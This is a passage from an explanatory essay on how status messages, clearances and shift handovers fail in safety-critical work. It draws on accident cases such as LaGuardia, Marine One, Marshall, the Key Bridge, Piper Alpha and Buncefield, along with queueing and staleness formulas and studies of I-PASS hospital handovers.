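| 23:37:07 | Truck 1 reads the clearance back | Starts to move | 87 feet up, 3,700 feet away |
| 23:37:12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop | About 400 feet from the runway, speeding up from 11 mph | 30 feet up, 2,550 feet away |
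| 23:37:17 | | Crosses the line where vehicles must hold, at 24 mph | Touches down 1,450 feet away |
| 23:37:20 | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again | Just over 100 feet from the runway, at 29 mph | Starts braking |
| 23:37:22 | | Enters the runway at 30 mph | About 400 feet away |

The collision came about two seconds later. The truck's turret operator recalled hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower's frequency without knowing whom it was for. He then heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", realised it was meant for his crew, and noticed that they were already on the runway. The controller had spoken to another aircraft just before the first call, so a listener could easily have thought the call was for that aircraft. At the time of the first call, the truck was still moving slowly and had room to stop.

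Truck 1 correctly read back an unsafe clearance. As with the technician's report about line 13, a read-back could confirm only that the words had been heard correctly. Checking the clearance against the situation on the runway would have required another source of information.

LaGuardia had two such sources. Red lights set into the taxiway warn drivers when an aircraft is approaching. They came on before the truck started moving and stayed on until about three seconds before the impact, when they went out just ahead of the jet, as designed. The truck drove past them. The tower also had a display that combines radar with signals from transponders, which broadcast a vehicle's identity and position. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder. The display showed them as two radar targets, could not match the truck's track with the jet's, and gave no alert.

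The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had recommended in May 2025 that airports fit transponders to emergency vehicles, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. Just before the preliminary report came out, the airport's operator said it had made no equipment changes. Six days later, Fortune (2026) reported that LaGuardia's emergency vehicles now had trackers. The NTSB has not found that a transponder would have prevented the accident. The controller would still have needed an alert early enough to tell the crew to stop, and the crew would have had to recognise that the instruction was for them.

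### Marine One's unheard calls

On 4 August 2026, the US president's helicopter, Marine One, took off from the Ellipse, a park near the White House, as an airliner was leaving Reagan National Airport two miles to the south. Under a standing agreement, the helicopter's crew call the tower three minutes before lifting off with the president aboard. The tower then stops all departures. Close encounters near this airport get particular attention because a mid-air collision near it killed 67 people in January 2025.

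The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) on the incident found that the tower received nothing of the first call. The second was so broken up that the controller replied that it was unreadable. The crew then tried to pass the warning through the helicopter facility at a nearby military base, but that also failed. A third-party recording service picked up calls that the FAA's receivers missed, which is good evidence that the crew made them. Without the three-minute warning, a second controller cleared the airliner for take-off. In the NTSB's preliminary account, the helicopter reached the tower by radio only after it had climbed high enough for a clear line of sight.

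The FAA gives a different account in a statement quoted by CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard*. It says the warning arrived "by alternate means", a controller acknowledged it, and the tower was in contact with Marine One before take-off. The two accounts conflict on whether the backup worked and on when contact began. A recording described by CBS News supports the NTSB's account of the backup. When the helicopter appeared, the controller speaking to it said, "OK, no three minutes, roger, proceed as briefed." A different controller may have taken the message and not passed it on, in which case both accounts would be partly right. The investigation is still open.

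Preliminary estimates put the two aircraft 0.82 nautical miles apart horizontally and 700 feet vertically at their closest. The NTSB notes that this would satisfy the radar minimum of 1.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Even so, the tower was not supposed to have any airliners departing.

Tower staff had complained that the three-minute calls were not reaching them. At a meeting on 30 July, five days before the incident, the helicopter squadron replied that communications "had been spotty", and both sides agreed on the backup plan, under which crews who could not reach the tower would try another route, such as a relay through another aircraft. But the technicians who maintained the tower's radios told the NTSB that nobody had reported a problem with the frequency until after the incident. Once they knew of it, they found that the Ellipse had no adequate line of sight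 to the radio site, and the FAA moved the radios to the top of the tower. Test calls from the Ellipse then came through clearly.

### Why another acknowledgement never settles it

Suppose Marine One's first call had arrived and the tower controller had replied, "Roger, three minutes." The controller would not know whether the reply had got through. The helicopter crew could acknowledge it, but then they would not know whether their acknowledgement had arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described it in 1975, and Jim Gray restated it in terms of generals in 1978.

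Two allied generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at the same hour and lose if only one does. They have not agreed on an hour, and they can communicate only by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. No procedure can guarantee both that neither general ever attacks alone and that they attack together if enough messengers get through.

The proof assumes that one exists and derives a contradiction:

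1. Among all the ways the procedure can end in a joint attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. Call that number n.
2. Look at the last message delivered. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so the sender can't tell whether it arrived. The sender would attack even if the enemy had captured that messenger.
3. Suppose that the enemy does capture that messenger and every later one. The sender still attacks. Since the procedure never allows a lone attack, the other general must attack too.
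4. This is a joint attack with only n − 1 delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of n, unless n was zero to begin with.
5. If n is zero, both generals attack at the same hour without having received a single message. But they had no agreed hour, so this is impossible too.

Three-part communication ends when the sender says "that's correct", without knowing whether the receiver heard it. A fourth part would leave the receiver unsure instead, and a fifth would leave the sender unsure again, so the exchange has to stop somewhere.

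Repeating a call can still make failure unlikely if the calls fail independently. If each call has a probability p of getting lost, all k calls get lost with probability p^k, so with p at 10%, three calls all fail once in a thousand times. The calls from the Ellipse were not independent because the same obstruction lay in the path of each one, and in that situation repeating a call helps little. A relay by a different route was the right idea, but nobody appears to have tested it from the place where it would be needed.

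### Making silence mean "stop"

Airports and utilities avoid the generals' difficulty by setting themselves an easier task. The generals must act together, whereas two aircraft need only avoid using the same runway at the same time, and it does no harm if neither uses it for a minute. So a crew waits at the holding point until it hears a clearance. After giving one, the controller keeps everyone else off the runway until that aircraft has left it. If the clearance is lost, the crew keeps waiting, and if the read-back is lost, the controller keeps the runway reserved and calls again. Either loss causes a delay, and neither party has to be certain of what the other knows.

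The "alternative action" in the grid standard can work in the same way, if a controller who hears no reply leaves a line switched off. At Goa, by contrast, the taxiway's red stop lights were dark that morning, and the captain took the missing signal as a sign to proceed.

Another flaw in the three-minute agreement at Reagan National was that the tower stopped departures only when it heard the call, so airliners kept leaving when it heard nothing. It is safer for the helicopter to stay on the ground until the tower acknowledges the call. The FAA says the helicopter did wait for an acknowledgement on 4 August, but the NTSB says it took off without an answer. Those guarding a president may not want the helicopter to sit in a park while someone fixes a radio, but an agreement can allow for this by naming a second channel and requiring that it be tested.

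As with the firefighters under line 12, this rule does not protect people who have already been told they can go ahead. Truck 1 had its clearance, and so did the jet at Changi until the controller cancelled it. If their crews missed an instruction to stop, they would carry on. One remedy is a permission that expires unless the sender keeps renewing it. Some European trains get their authority to move by radio, and railways can set them to brake automatically if contact drops for too long. A tower controller can't renew every clearance by voice every few seconds, so cancelling one depends on another message getting through or on a physical signal such as a red light, though the red lights at LaGuardia were on.

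## How delay makes a true status false

The risk that a status has gone stale depends on how old it is and how often the condition changes.

### The simplest model

Suppose a road in a flooded district opens or closes at random, once every two hours on average. The chance of a change in any one minute is about 1 in 120. The chance of no change in 30 minutes is 119/120 to the power of 30, or about 78%. So there is about a 22% chance that the road has opened or closed since a 30-minute-old report.

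For any rate and any age, the probability of at least one change is

1 − e^(−λa)

where λ is the average number of changes per hour, a is the age of the status in hours and e is about 2.718. In the example both λ and a are 0.5, which gives 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. After two hours the probability is 63%.

The formula assumes that the status was true when produced, that changes occur independently and at a constant rate, and that any change makes the status false. The last assumption is too pessimistic for a road that can only be open or closed, because a second change makes the old report true again. The probability that the report is wrong is then (1 − e^(−2λa))/2, which is 20% after half an hour and never rises above one half.

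The assumption that status changes at a constant rate is harder to defend. On line 12, the contractor's crew needs the power off until the insulators are done, so a change soon after 09:50 is very unlikely, while one in the afternoon is certain. In a fire or flood, by contrast, conditions change fastest just when the most people are asking about them. The harm from an old status need not grow steadily either. For the firefighters under line 12, an old answer does no harm until 14:30, when it could kill them. *The Cost of Delay in Status Updates and their Value* (2018) allows for such uneven growth in its mathematics.

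### Age of information

A receiver who gets repeated reports needs another measure, the age of information, which is the time since the source produced the newest status the receiver has. It grows by one second every second until a fresher report arrives. If that report took four minutes to arrive, the age drops to four minutes, not to zero.

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) used this measure to work out how often a source should report. In the simplest case, reports arrive at random times at a single channel, such as one radio operator, who deals with them in order of arrival. The time each one takes is also random. The average age is then

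(1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of reports the channel can handle per minute, so 1/μ is the average handling time. The load, ρ, is the rate at which reports arrive divided by μ. At a load of 0.5, the channel is busy half the time. If handling takes one minute on average, the formula gives these results:

| Load ρ | 1 | 1/ρ | ρ²/(1 − ρ) | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 11.0 minutes |
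| 0.53 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.60 | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 8.10 | 10.2 minutes |

At a load of 0.1, each report arrives almost at once, but the next follows ten minutes later on average. At 0.9, the source sends a report nearly every minute, but the reports wait in a queue and are already old when they reach the receiver. The average age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, when the channel is idle about 47% of the time, according to the survey *Age of Information* (2020).

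Kaul and colleagues point out that the reporting rate that keeps information freshest is neither the rate that gets the most reports through nor the rate that gets each report through fastest. A manager could easily mistake the radio operator's idle time for waste. Judging the operator by the number of messages handled would push the load towards 1, and the receiver's information would get older.

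Regular timing helps at high loads, because evenly spaced reports are less likely to pile up. Discarding reports helps too. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) analyses a channel that turns away any report arriving while it is busy. At a load of 0.9, this cuts the average age in the example from 10.2 minutes to 2.6. The receiver loses little from a discarded report, because at that load the source will soon send a newer one. Discarding works only if each report replaces the one before it, so it would be a bad way to handle callers who are each reporting a different fallen wire.

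### Waiting on a hotline

Callers with different news have to wait for someone to answer. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics of telephone queues in the 1910s, and call centres still use his Erlang C formula to decide how many people they need.

Take a utility's emergency line with four answerers and calls that last three minutes on average. Let A be the average number of busy lines, which is the number of calls per minute multiplied by three. Forty calls an hour make A equal to 2, and 76 calls an hour make it 3.8. The formula compares the weight of the situations in which somebody is free with the weight of those in which all four are busy:

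| Step | A = 2 | A = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody free: 1 + A + A²/2 + A³/6 | 6.33 | 21.17 |
| All four busy: (A⁴/24) × 4/(4 − A) | 1.33 | 173.76 |
| Chance of having to wait: second row ÷ sum of both | 17% | 89% |
| Average wait: that chance × 3/(4 − A) minutes | 0.26 minutes, or 16 seconds | 13.4 minutes |

The number of calls has not quite doubled, but the average wait is about 50 times as long because the spare capacity, 4 − A, has shrunk from two answerers to a fifth of one. At 80 calls an hour there is no spare capacity, and the queue grows without limit.

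The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and that nobody hangs up. In an emergency, many people call about the same event, some give up and redial, and calls may run longer than usual. The 13 minutes is also a long-run average, which a short surge may never reach. Still, the formula shows why a hotline can work well for years and then fail in an emergency. Long hold times on a robotaxi company's hotline were among the problems during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

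The longer a caller waits on hold, the older their information is when they report it. If the flooded road was open when the caller dialled, there is about an 11% chance that it has closed at least once during a 13.4-minute wait.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge owned the pipeline and ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how the staff there took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture.

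The pipe failed at 17:58, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Pressure at the nearby Marshall pumping station fell to zero and several alarms went off, including one from software that compares the amount of oil entering the line with the amount leaving it. An analyst who interpreted the software's alarms attributed this one to column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. The alarm then cleared, which reassured the operators. But this kind of alarm clears after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing, so its absence over the next ten hours did not show whether the pipe was leaking.

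| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17:58–18:03 | 5 min | Instruments detect the rupture and the leak alarm sounds |
| 18:03–21:25 | 3 h 22 min | Staff blame column separation; the line stays shut down |
| 21:25–04:04 | 6 h 39 min | A resident calls 911 about a smell; firefighters look for natural gas and find none |
| 04:04–07:20 | 3 h 16 min | Staff restart the line, pump for an hour, stop and confer |
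| 07:20–10:16 | 2 h 56 min | Staff restart it again and pump for half an hour; a new shift queries the missing oil |
| 10:16–11:17 | 1 h 1 min | A regional manager sees no need to send anyone to look and is content with a third start |
| 11:17–11:18 | 1 min | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek; staff begin closing valves |

The total is 17 hours and 20 minutes. The instruments took five minutes of that, and the first response to the outside call took one. For the rest of the time, people had evidence of the leak but explained it away or did not pass it on, so a faster data link would have made no difference.

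There was also plenty of time to act. The line stood idle for just over ten hours before the first restart at 04:04, and the two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the estimated spill. Anyone who recognised the rupture before the first restart could have prevented most of the damage. The first resident called 911 more than six and a half hours before that restart.

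Nobody at the 911 centre or the fire department called Enbridge. The firefighters left at 22:54 without finding the source of the smell. Seven more people called 911 in the 14 hours after the first call, and the dispatchers told them the fire department had already investigated. That was true, but by morning the search was many hours old, and it had covered only one kind of leak. The NTSB concluded that if the firefighters had found the break and called Enbridge, the two restarts might not have happened.

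Staff in Edmonton took the lack of calls as a sign that there was no rupture. The regional manager reasoned that if there were one, "someone's going to notice that" and smell it. People had been smelling it since the previous evening, but they were reporting it to a different organisation, and the control room did not call anyone in Marshall to ask.

Enbridge still had a rule that could have limited the spill. The rule, introduced after an accident in 1991, required operators to stop the pumps if they could not explain an alarm or restore a separated column within ten minutes. In effect, operators could assume the pipe was intact for only ten minutes unless somebody could confirm it. On the first restart, the leak alarm returned after eight minutes and the pressure beyond Marshall stayed near zero. The staff used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and they pumped for almost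 an hour.

At the rate the operator reported that morning, ten minutes of pumping would have put about 66,000 gallons into the pipe. Two restarts kept to the ten-minute limit would have added roughly a fifth of what the actual restarts did. But one operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Column separation was a familiar explanation for alarms, and few staff had ever seen a rupture, so exceeding the limit had probably seemed harmless before.

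### Four minutes at the Key Bridge

The people who had to warn those on Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024 worked much faster and had far less time. The container ship *Dali* was leaving the harbour when it lost electrical power at 01:25:00. It hit one of the bridge's piers 4 minutes and 9 seconds later. Seven road workers and an inspector were on the bridge, and six of the workers died. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives the timing of the warning to the second.

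The first delay arose on the ship. The harbour pilot, who was directing it, asked whether it still had steering, and the second mate and the helmsman both said yes. That had been true about 15 seconds earlier, but the power had since failed, stopping the pumps that moved the rudder. The helmsman did not report until 01:25:47 that the ship was turning despite full opposite rudder. Twelve seconds later, the pilot phoned the dispatcher of the local pilots' association and asked for the bridge to be closed.

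| Link in the chain | Time taken | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails; the pilot phones the dispatcher | 59 s | 3 min 10 s |
| The dispatcher finds the number of the Maryland Transportation Authority, which ran the bridge, and phones it | 45 s | 2 min 25 s |
| The authority's duty officer contacts the police at both ends of the bridge | 69 s | 1 min 16 s |
| The police block the road | 28 s | 48 s |

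No traffic was crossing when the ship struck, and the NTSB credits the pilots, the dispatcher and the authority with preventing more deaths. The order reached the police 1 minute and 54 seconds after the pilot's call, just within the two minutes that California gives driverless fleets to act on an electronic order to avoid an area. Conversation between the pilot, the dispatcher and the duty officer took only about 30 seconds, and most of the rest went to finding a phone number and reaching the next person.

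Luck played a part, since the bridge had no warning system of its own and the police were there only because of the roadworks. The pilots' emergency protocol also told the dispatcher to contact the Coast Guard. The dispatcher noticed the authority's number on the contact list and, following older training, called it first. The Coast Guard call ended 78 seconds after the call to the authority did. If the dispatcher had called the Coast Guard first, the warning might have reached the police more than a minute later, a delay longer than the 48-second margin. The association has since changed its protocol so that dispatchers call the authority first.

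The warning never reached the road crew. The police could have contacted the crew through the inspector, who had exchanged phone numbers with both the police and the crew's foreman, but nobody had agreed on a procedure for this and the police did not call. Around the time the road closed, the duty officer asked about the crew. The officer at the north end planned to drive out and warn them once a colleague arrived to take over the roadblock. This plan left the crew's warning until after the road closure, although someone could have phoned it through while the police were moving their cars.

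Whether a call would have saved the workers is uncertain; the NTSB says only that they "may have had sufficient time". They were on a break in their vehicles and would have had to drive south to reach safety, 1,694 feet for the nearer group and 2,928 feet for the farther one. The first span began to fall 82 seconds after the police received their order. If making the call and starting the engines had taken 30 seconds, the nearer vehicles would have needed to average about 22 mph and the farther ones about 38 mph, some of them towing generators.

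A shared channel would have improved their chances far more. If the pilot's call had reached the crew directly at 01:25:59, they would have had 196 seconds. Allowing the same 30 seconds to start moving, even the farther group would have needed to average only 12 mph. The NTSB asked the committee responsible for the national standard on road-work safety to require an effective and immediate way of alerting crews on bridges over shipping channels. The crew's contract had already required a phone or radio, but that equipment could help only if someone was responsible for calling them.

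### A time and an expiry on every status

The fire commander under line 12 could not tell how long the 09:50 answer would hold. A better answer would have been: "Line 12 is dead and earthed, tested at 09:25. This status is good until 13:30. After that, treat the line as live unless we renew this." Everyone who relays the message should include the time of the test.

The staleness formula gives a first estimate of how long a status should last. If the receiver can accept a probability p that the condition has changed, the longest safe age is

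a = −ln(1 − p)/λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the flooded road, with one change every two hours, a 5% risk allows about six minutes and a 1% risk about 72 seconds. Few people could renew a status that often by telephone.

The utility decides when line 12 goes live, so it can promise not to restore the power before 13:30. While that promise holds, λ is close to zero. Nobody can make such a promise about a river or a drifting ship, so the receiver needs a live feed or an alarm. An expiry time would not have helped the crew on the Key Bridge, but it might have helped at Marshall. If the firefighters' finding of "no gas" had expired after an hour, later calls would have been a reason to send someone out again, though a second search for natural gas could also have missed the oil.

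Short expiry times also create work. Suppose 20 field crews each have to renew a status every 15 minutes by calling the four-person emergency line. They would make 80 three-minute calls an hour, which would take up all four people's time and leave nobody to take a report of a fallen wire. If the crews renewed every 30 minutes instead, they would make 40 calls an hour, and the average wait would be back to 16 seconds or less, provided nobody else called.

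## Handing over unfinished work at shift changes, under permits and in hospitals

A crew that phones in to renew a status passes on a single fact, such as that line 12 is still dead, but the foreman who goes home at 13:00 has to pass on a half-finished job. Suppose six of the twelve towers have new insulators, and on the seventh one insulator hangs from a temporary pin because the right bolt has not arrived. The relief foreman needs to know about the pin before anyone climbs, but won't know to ask about it. The outgoing foreman has worked beside it for an hour and may no longer think it worth mentioning. A read-back would not reveal the omission, because it repeats only what was said.

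Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides an effective handover into preparation by the outgoing staff, an exchange of information between shifts, and cross-checking by the incoming staff as they take over. On line 12, the outgoing foreman would walk the line and note the state of each tower, the two foremen would talk through the notes, and the relief foreman would inspect the towers and earth clamps before sending anyone up. Preparation makes the outgoing foreman less likely to forget the pin. If the outgoing foreman still forgets it, the relief foreman can find it only by cross-checking.

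HSE wants handovers to take place face to face, in speech and in writing, with both people responsible for the result. It also advises planning maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, since most of the accidents it attributes to failed handovers involved planned maintenance. No site can give every handover an hour, so HSE tells employers to identify the riskier ones. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, list them:

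- handovers to someone returning from a long absence
- handovers between experienced and inexperienced staff
- handovers while the plant is behaving abnormally
- handovers in the middle of a maintenance job
- handovers while a safety system is overridden or out of service

Guidance for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and spaceflight gives similar advice, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Wilkinson and Lardner themselves say that much of that guidance derives from HSE's material and Lardner's unpublished 1992 master's thesis. They conclude that industry needs to apply the existing guidance and does not need more research. The accidents below support applying the guidance, but it is harder to accept that no more research is needed when so much rests on one thesis.

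### Two permits for one pump

A permit to work is a written authorisation that states what work a crew may do on which equipment, and what condition the equipment is in. Operators use it to tell a maintenance crew that a pump is safe to work on. The crew returns it to tell the operators that the pump is fit to run, or suspends it to tell them that the job is unfinished.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental. Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane, into the oil pipeline to shore. One ran while the other was on standby. On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of service under two permits. One was for repairs to its motor coupling, and that work had not started. The other was for its pressure relief valve, which a contractor had taken away for testing. The contractor's workers had almost certainly closed the open pipe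 with a blind flange, a solid metal plate. Nobody tested the plate for leaks, according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), which draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

At the end of the day shift, no crane was free to lift the valve back into place, so the work had to wait until morning. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the maintenance supervisor took the permit to the control room, found the operators deep in conversation, wrote "SUSP" on it for "suspended" and left it on the desk. Occidental's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign the permit together. But they had to do this when the operators were busy with their own handover, and maintenance staff had got into the habit of signing alone.

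The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of the inquiry's report, records that the operators discussed the repair of pump A at the shift change but that nobody mentioned the valve. Nobody had noted it in the control room log or the maintenance log. So the night shift knew, correctly, that pump A was down for a repair that had not begun, which suggested that the pump was still intact.

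Pump B tripped at about 21:45 and would not restart. The night shift then apparently started bringing pump A back into service, which required restoring its electrical power and reconnecting the air supply that worked its valves. Those valves had no locks. Condensate escaped around the plate, perhaps as little as 30 kilograms in half a minute, and the first explosion followed at about 22:00. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

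The inquiry called this the most likely cause. Most of the physical evidence had sunk, so the investigators relied largely on witnesses. The evidence that the valve job was left out of the handover is stronger than the evidence about exactly where the leak began.

The night shift could not easily have found out for itself that the valve was missing. Macleod and Richardson write that suspended permits went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location, so someone looking for everything about pump A would have had to search the whole file. The Center for Chemical Process Safety thinks it likely that one permit was in the control room and the other in the safety office. Neither permit referred to the other. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that only a check in the field would have revealed the missing valve. Even that check could easily have failed, because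 the valve belonged one floor up, about 15 metres from the pump, and an operator who inspected only the pump would have seen nothing wrong.

Filing permits by equipment would have put both sheets in the same place. Physical locks would have been better still. If each permit has its own padlock on the pump's isolating valves, and each key stays with its permit, an operator who clears the coupling job is still stopped by a second lock and has to find out why it is there. The pump then stays off by default, even if nobody mentions the relief valve.

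An accident that killed a contractor's rigger on Occidental's platform in September 1987 had already exposed faults in both the permit system and the shift handovers. But the safety operator who monitored the permits reported no problems, and because managers heard no bad news, they thought they "knew that things were going all right".

Managers on the neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, which sent oil into the same pipeline to shore, also misread silence. They knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how bad it was, and assumed that someone would tell them if they needed to shut down, but the explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications. Their oil flowed back and fed the fire under Piper Alpha's gas pipelines until Tartan began to stop its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson think that an earlier shutdown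 would probably have made a difference. It would have had to come quickly, since the first gas pipeline burst at about 22:20.

### Who knew the flow rate at Buncefield

On Piper Alpha, the permit at least reached the control room. At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, the people filling a tank could not reliably find out how fast fuel was arriving, because another organisation controlled the pipeline.

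Three pipelines fed the terminal where the accident happened. Its own supervisors controlled one, the Finaline. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, known as the UKOP lines. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators of major-hazard sites in England and Wales, describes how differently this left the supervisors placed:

| | Finaline | UKOP lines |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the flow | The terminal's supervisors | Staff elsewhere |
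| Live flow reading for the supervisors | Yes | No |
| Place in the handover paperwork | Yes | None; notes were ad hoc |
| How to stop the flow in an emergency | A button in the control room | A phone call to another terminal, a call point on a neighbouring site, or an automatic switch on the tank |

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from the UKOP South line began to flow into Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's level gauge stuck, and its reading stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors knowing. If a tank has room for another 1,000 cubic metres, that increase cuts the time until it overflows from 109 minutes to 67.

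In theory the supervisors could work out the flow from how fast the tank was filling. That calculation relied on the gauge, so when the gauge stuck they lost both the level and the flow. A flow reading from the pipeline's operators would have been independent of the gauge, and anyone could have multiplied it by the time since the last good level reading and seen that the display was wrong. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed.

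The automatic switch, meant to stop the flow if the tank got too full, also failed. It needed a padlock to hold a test lever in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Petrol was spilling from the roof by 05:37. The vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

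The supervisors that night were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Large batches of petrol were arriving through both the Finaline and UKOP South. The regulators blame the confusion on poor handovers and overlapping screens. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for a handover, which was unpaid, but John Wilkinson, who worked on the official investigation, says handovers usually took about ten.

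According to Wilkinson and Lardner, several of the handovers before the accident would have been on HSE's list of riskier handovers. One involved a supervisor who had been working alone for only six weeks. On the Saturday, one supervisor covered two roles, handed both over, and later took the work back. With twelve-hour shifts, the same two people often hand over to each other in this way. They have less to explain, but a supervisor who goes home with a wrong idea may get it back the next morning, with no newcomer to question it.

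The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor. They did not record these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Staff quickly lose track of a fault that they pass on only by word of mouth. If each handover has a 90% chance of including it, the chance that it is passed on through all ten handovers in five days of twelve-hour shifts is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the fault is logged, every later shift can read the original entry.

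It is debatable how much the handovers contributed. The regulators give the stuck gauge and the disabled switch as the immediate causes, and the supervisors relied on alarms that a stuck gauge could not trigger. Wilkinson and Lardner say that the handover failures contributed significantly. This is plausible because a supervisor who knew that UKOP South was filling Tank 912 would have had reason to expect its level to rise and to doubt a reading that stayed flat.

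Wilkinson and Lardner compare Buncefield with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery nine months earlier, where the night shift left the day shift an incomplete log of how far a start-up had progressed.

### I-PASS in nine hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients so often that researchers can measure the results. The evening handover is especially difficult. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor takes on more patients, hardly knows most of them, and has less supervision.

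The best-measured remedy is I-PASS, a training programme for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Its name is a list of what a handover should contain:

- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far and what the plan is
- **A**ction list: what the next doctor has to do
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do then
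- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor sums up and asks questions

For a child with asthma, the contingency plan might be "if her oxygen falls below 92%, call the senior doctor". This helps a night doctor who doesn't know what to ask, because it tells them what to look out for.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and counted again over the same six months a year later. Nurses searched patient records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

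| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Down 23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | Down 30% |
| Harm that no error caused | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | Not significant |

The headline percentages match the raw counts of 1,349 errors in 5,516 admissions before and 981 in 5,224 after. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

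In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed between the two periods, such as a new computer system or better staffing, could also explain the fall in errors. Researchers usually address this with a control group, meaning hospitals that carry on as before while researchers count their errors too, but this study had none. The nurses who collected the data also knew which period they were in.

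Three features of the study still make I-PASS the more likely explanation. The hospitals started using it in three waves, so a single outside event could not easily have produced the whole fall. If the nurses had simply searched less thoroughly the second time, harm not caused by errors would probably have fallen too, but it hardly changed. Handovers also improved on all 14 points that the researchers measured.

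I-PASS probably did prevent errors, but the overall reduction of 23% is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two of the other three, although handovers had improved at those two as well. Without the hospital that had the largest fall, the overall reduction is 17%. About two-fifths of the reduction across all nine came from a category called "other and multifactorial", and medication errors, the largest category, barely changed.

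### What later studies measured

The programme's largest follow-up reported a bigger effect, but it relied on surveys of residents, a weaker measure. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes the project, in which serious handover-related harm at 32 hospitals fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 events per person per year. The surveys had a response rate of 58.6%. Residents who had just taken the training may have wanted to report that it worked. They may also have become better at spotting failed handovers, which would hide part of the benefit.

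Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handover elements were still better 18 months after the intervention, but patients' readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes besides handover, so the study could have missed a modest benefit to patients.

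Many other studies measure only the handover itself. In *From Emails to EMR*, staff at a cancer centre who switched from email to I-PASS rated their handovers as more accurate and estimated that they took 1.7 minutes per patient instead of 3. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* describes an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital. Before the training, only two of 13 questionnaires recorded any mention of pending test results. Afterwards, staff covered the core items almost every time. Communication between doctors improved, but the audit did not measure harm to patients, and in the 2014 study handovers improved at three hospitals without a significant fall in errors.

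Getting staff to keep using I-PASS is another difficulty. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether experienced doctors will keep using a tool designed for trainees.

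Claims in this field have become exaggerated, much as happened with "every second accident". Starmer and colleagues wrote that communication failures, including those at handover, contribute to two-thirds of the most serious events reported to an American hospital accreditor. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* states that ineffective handovers alone are "responsible for" two-thirds of them.

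### The dispute over standard forms

Supporters of standard forms argue that the forms prevent omissions. A checklist also makes an organisation decide in advance which items staff must include, a point Plocher and colleagues take from earlier research. At Buncefield, anyone drawing up such a list carefully would have noticed that the paperwork had no place for two of the three pipelines.

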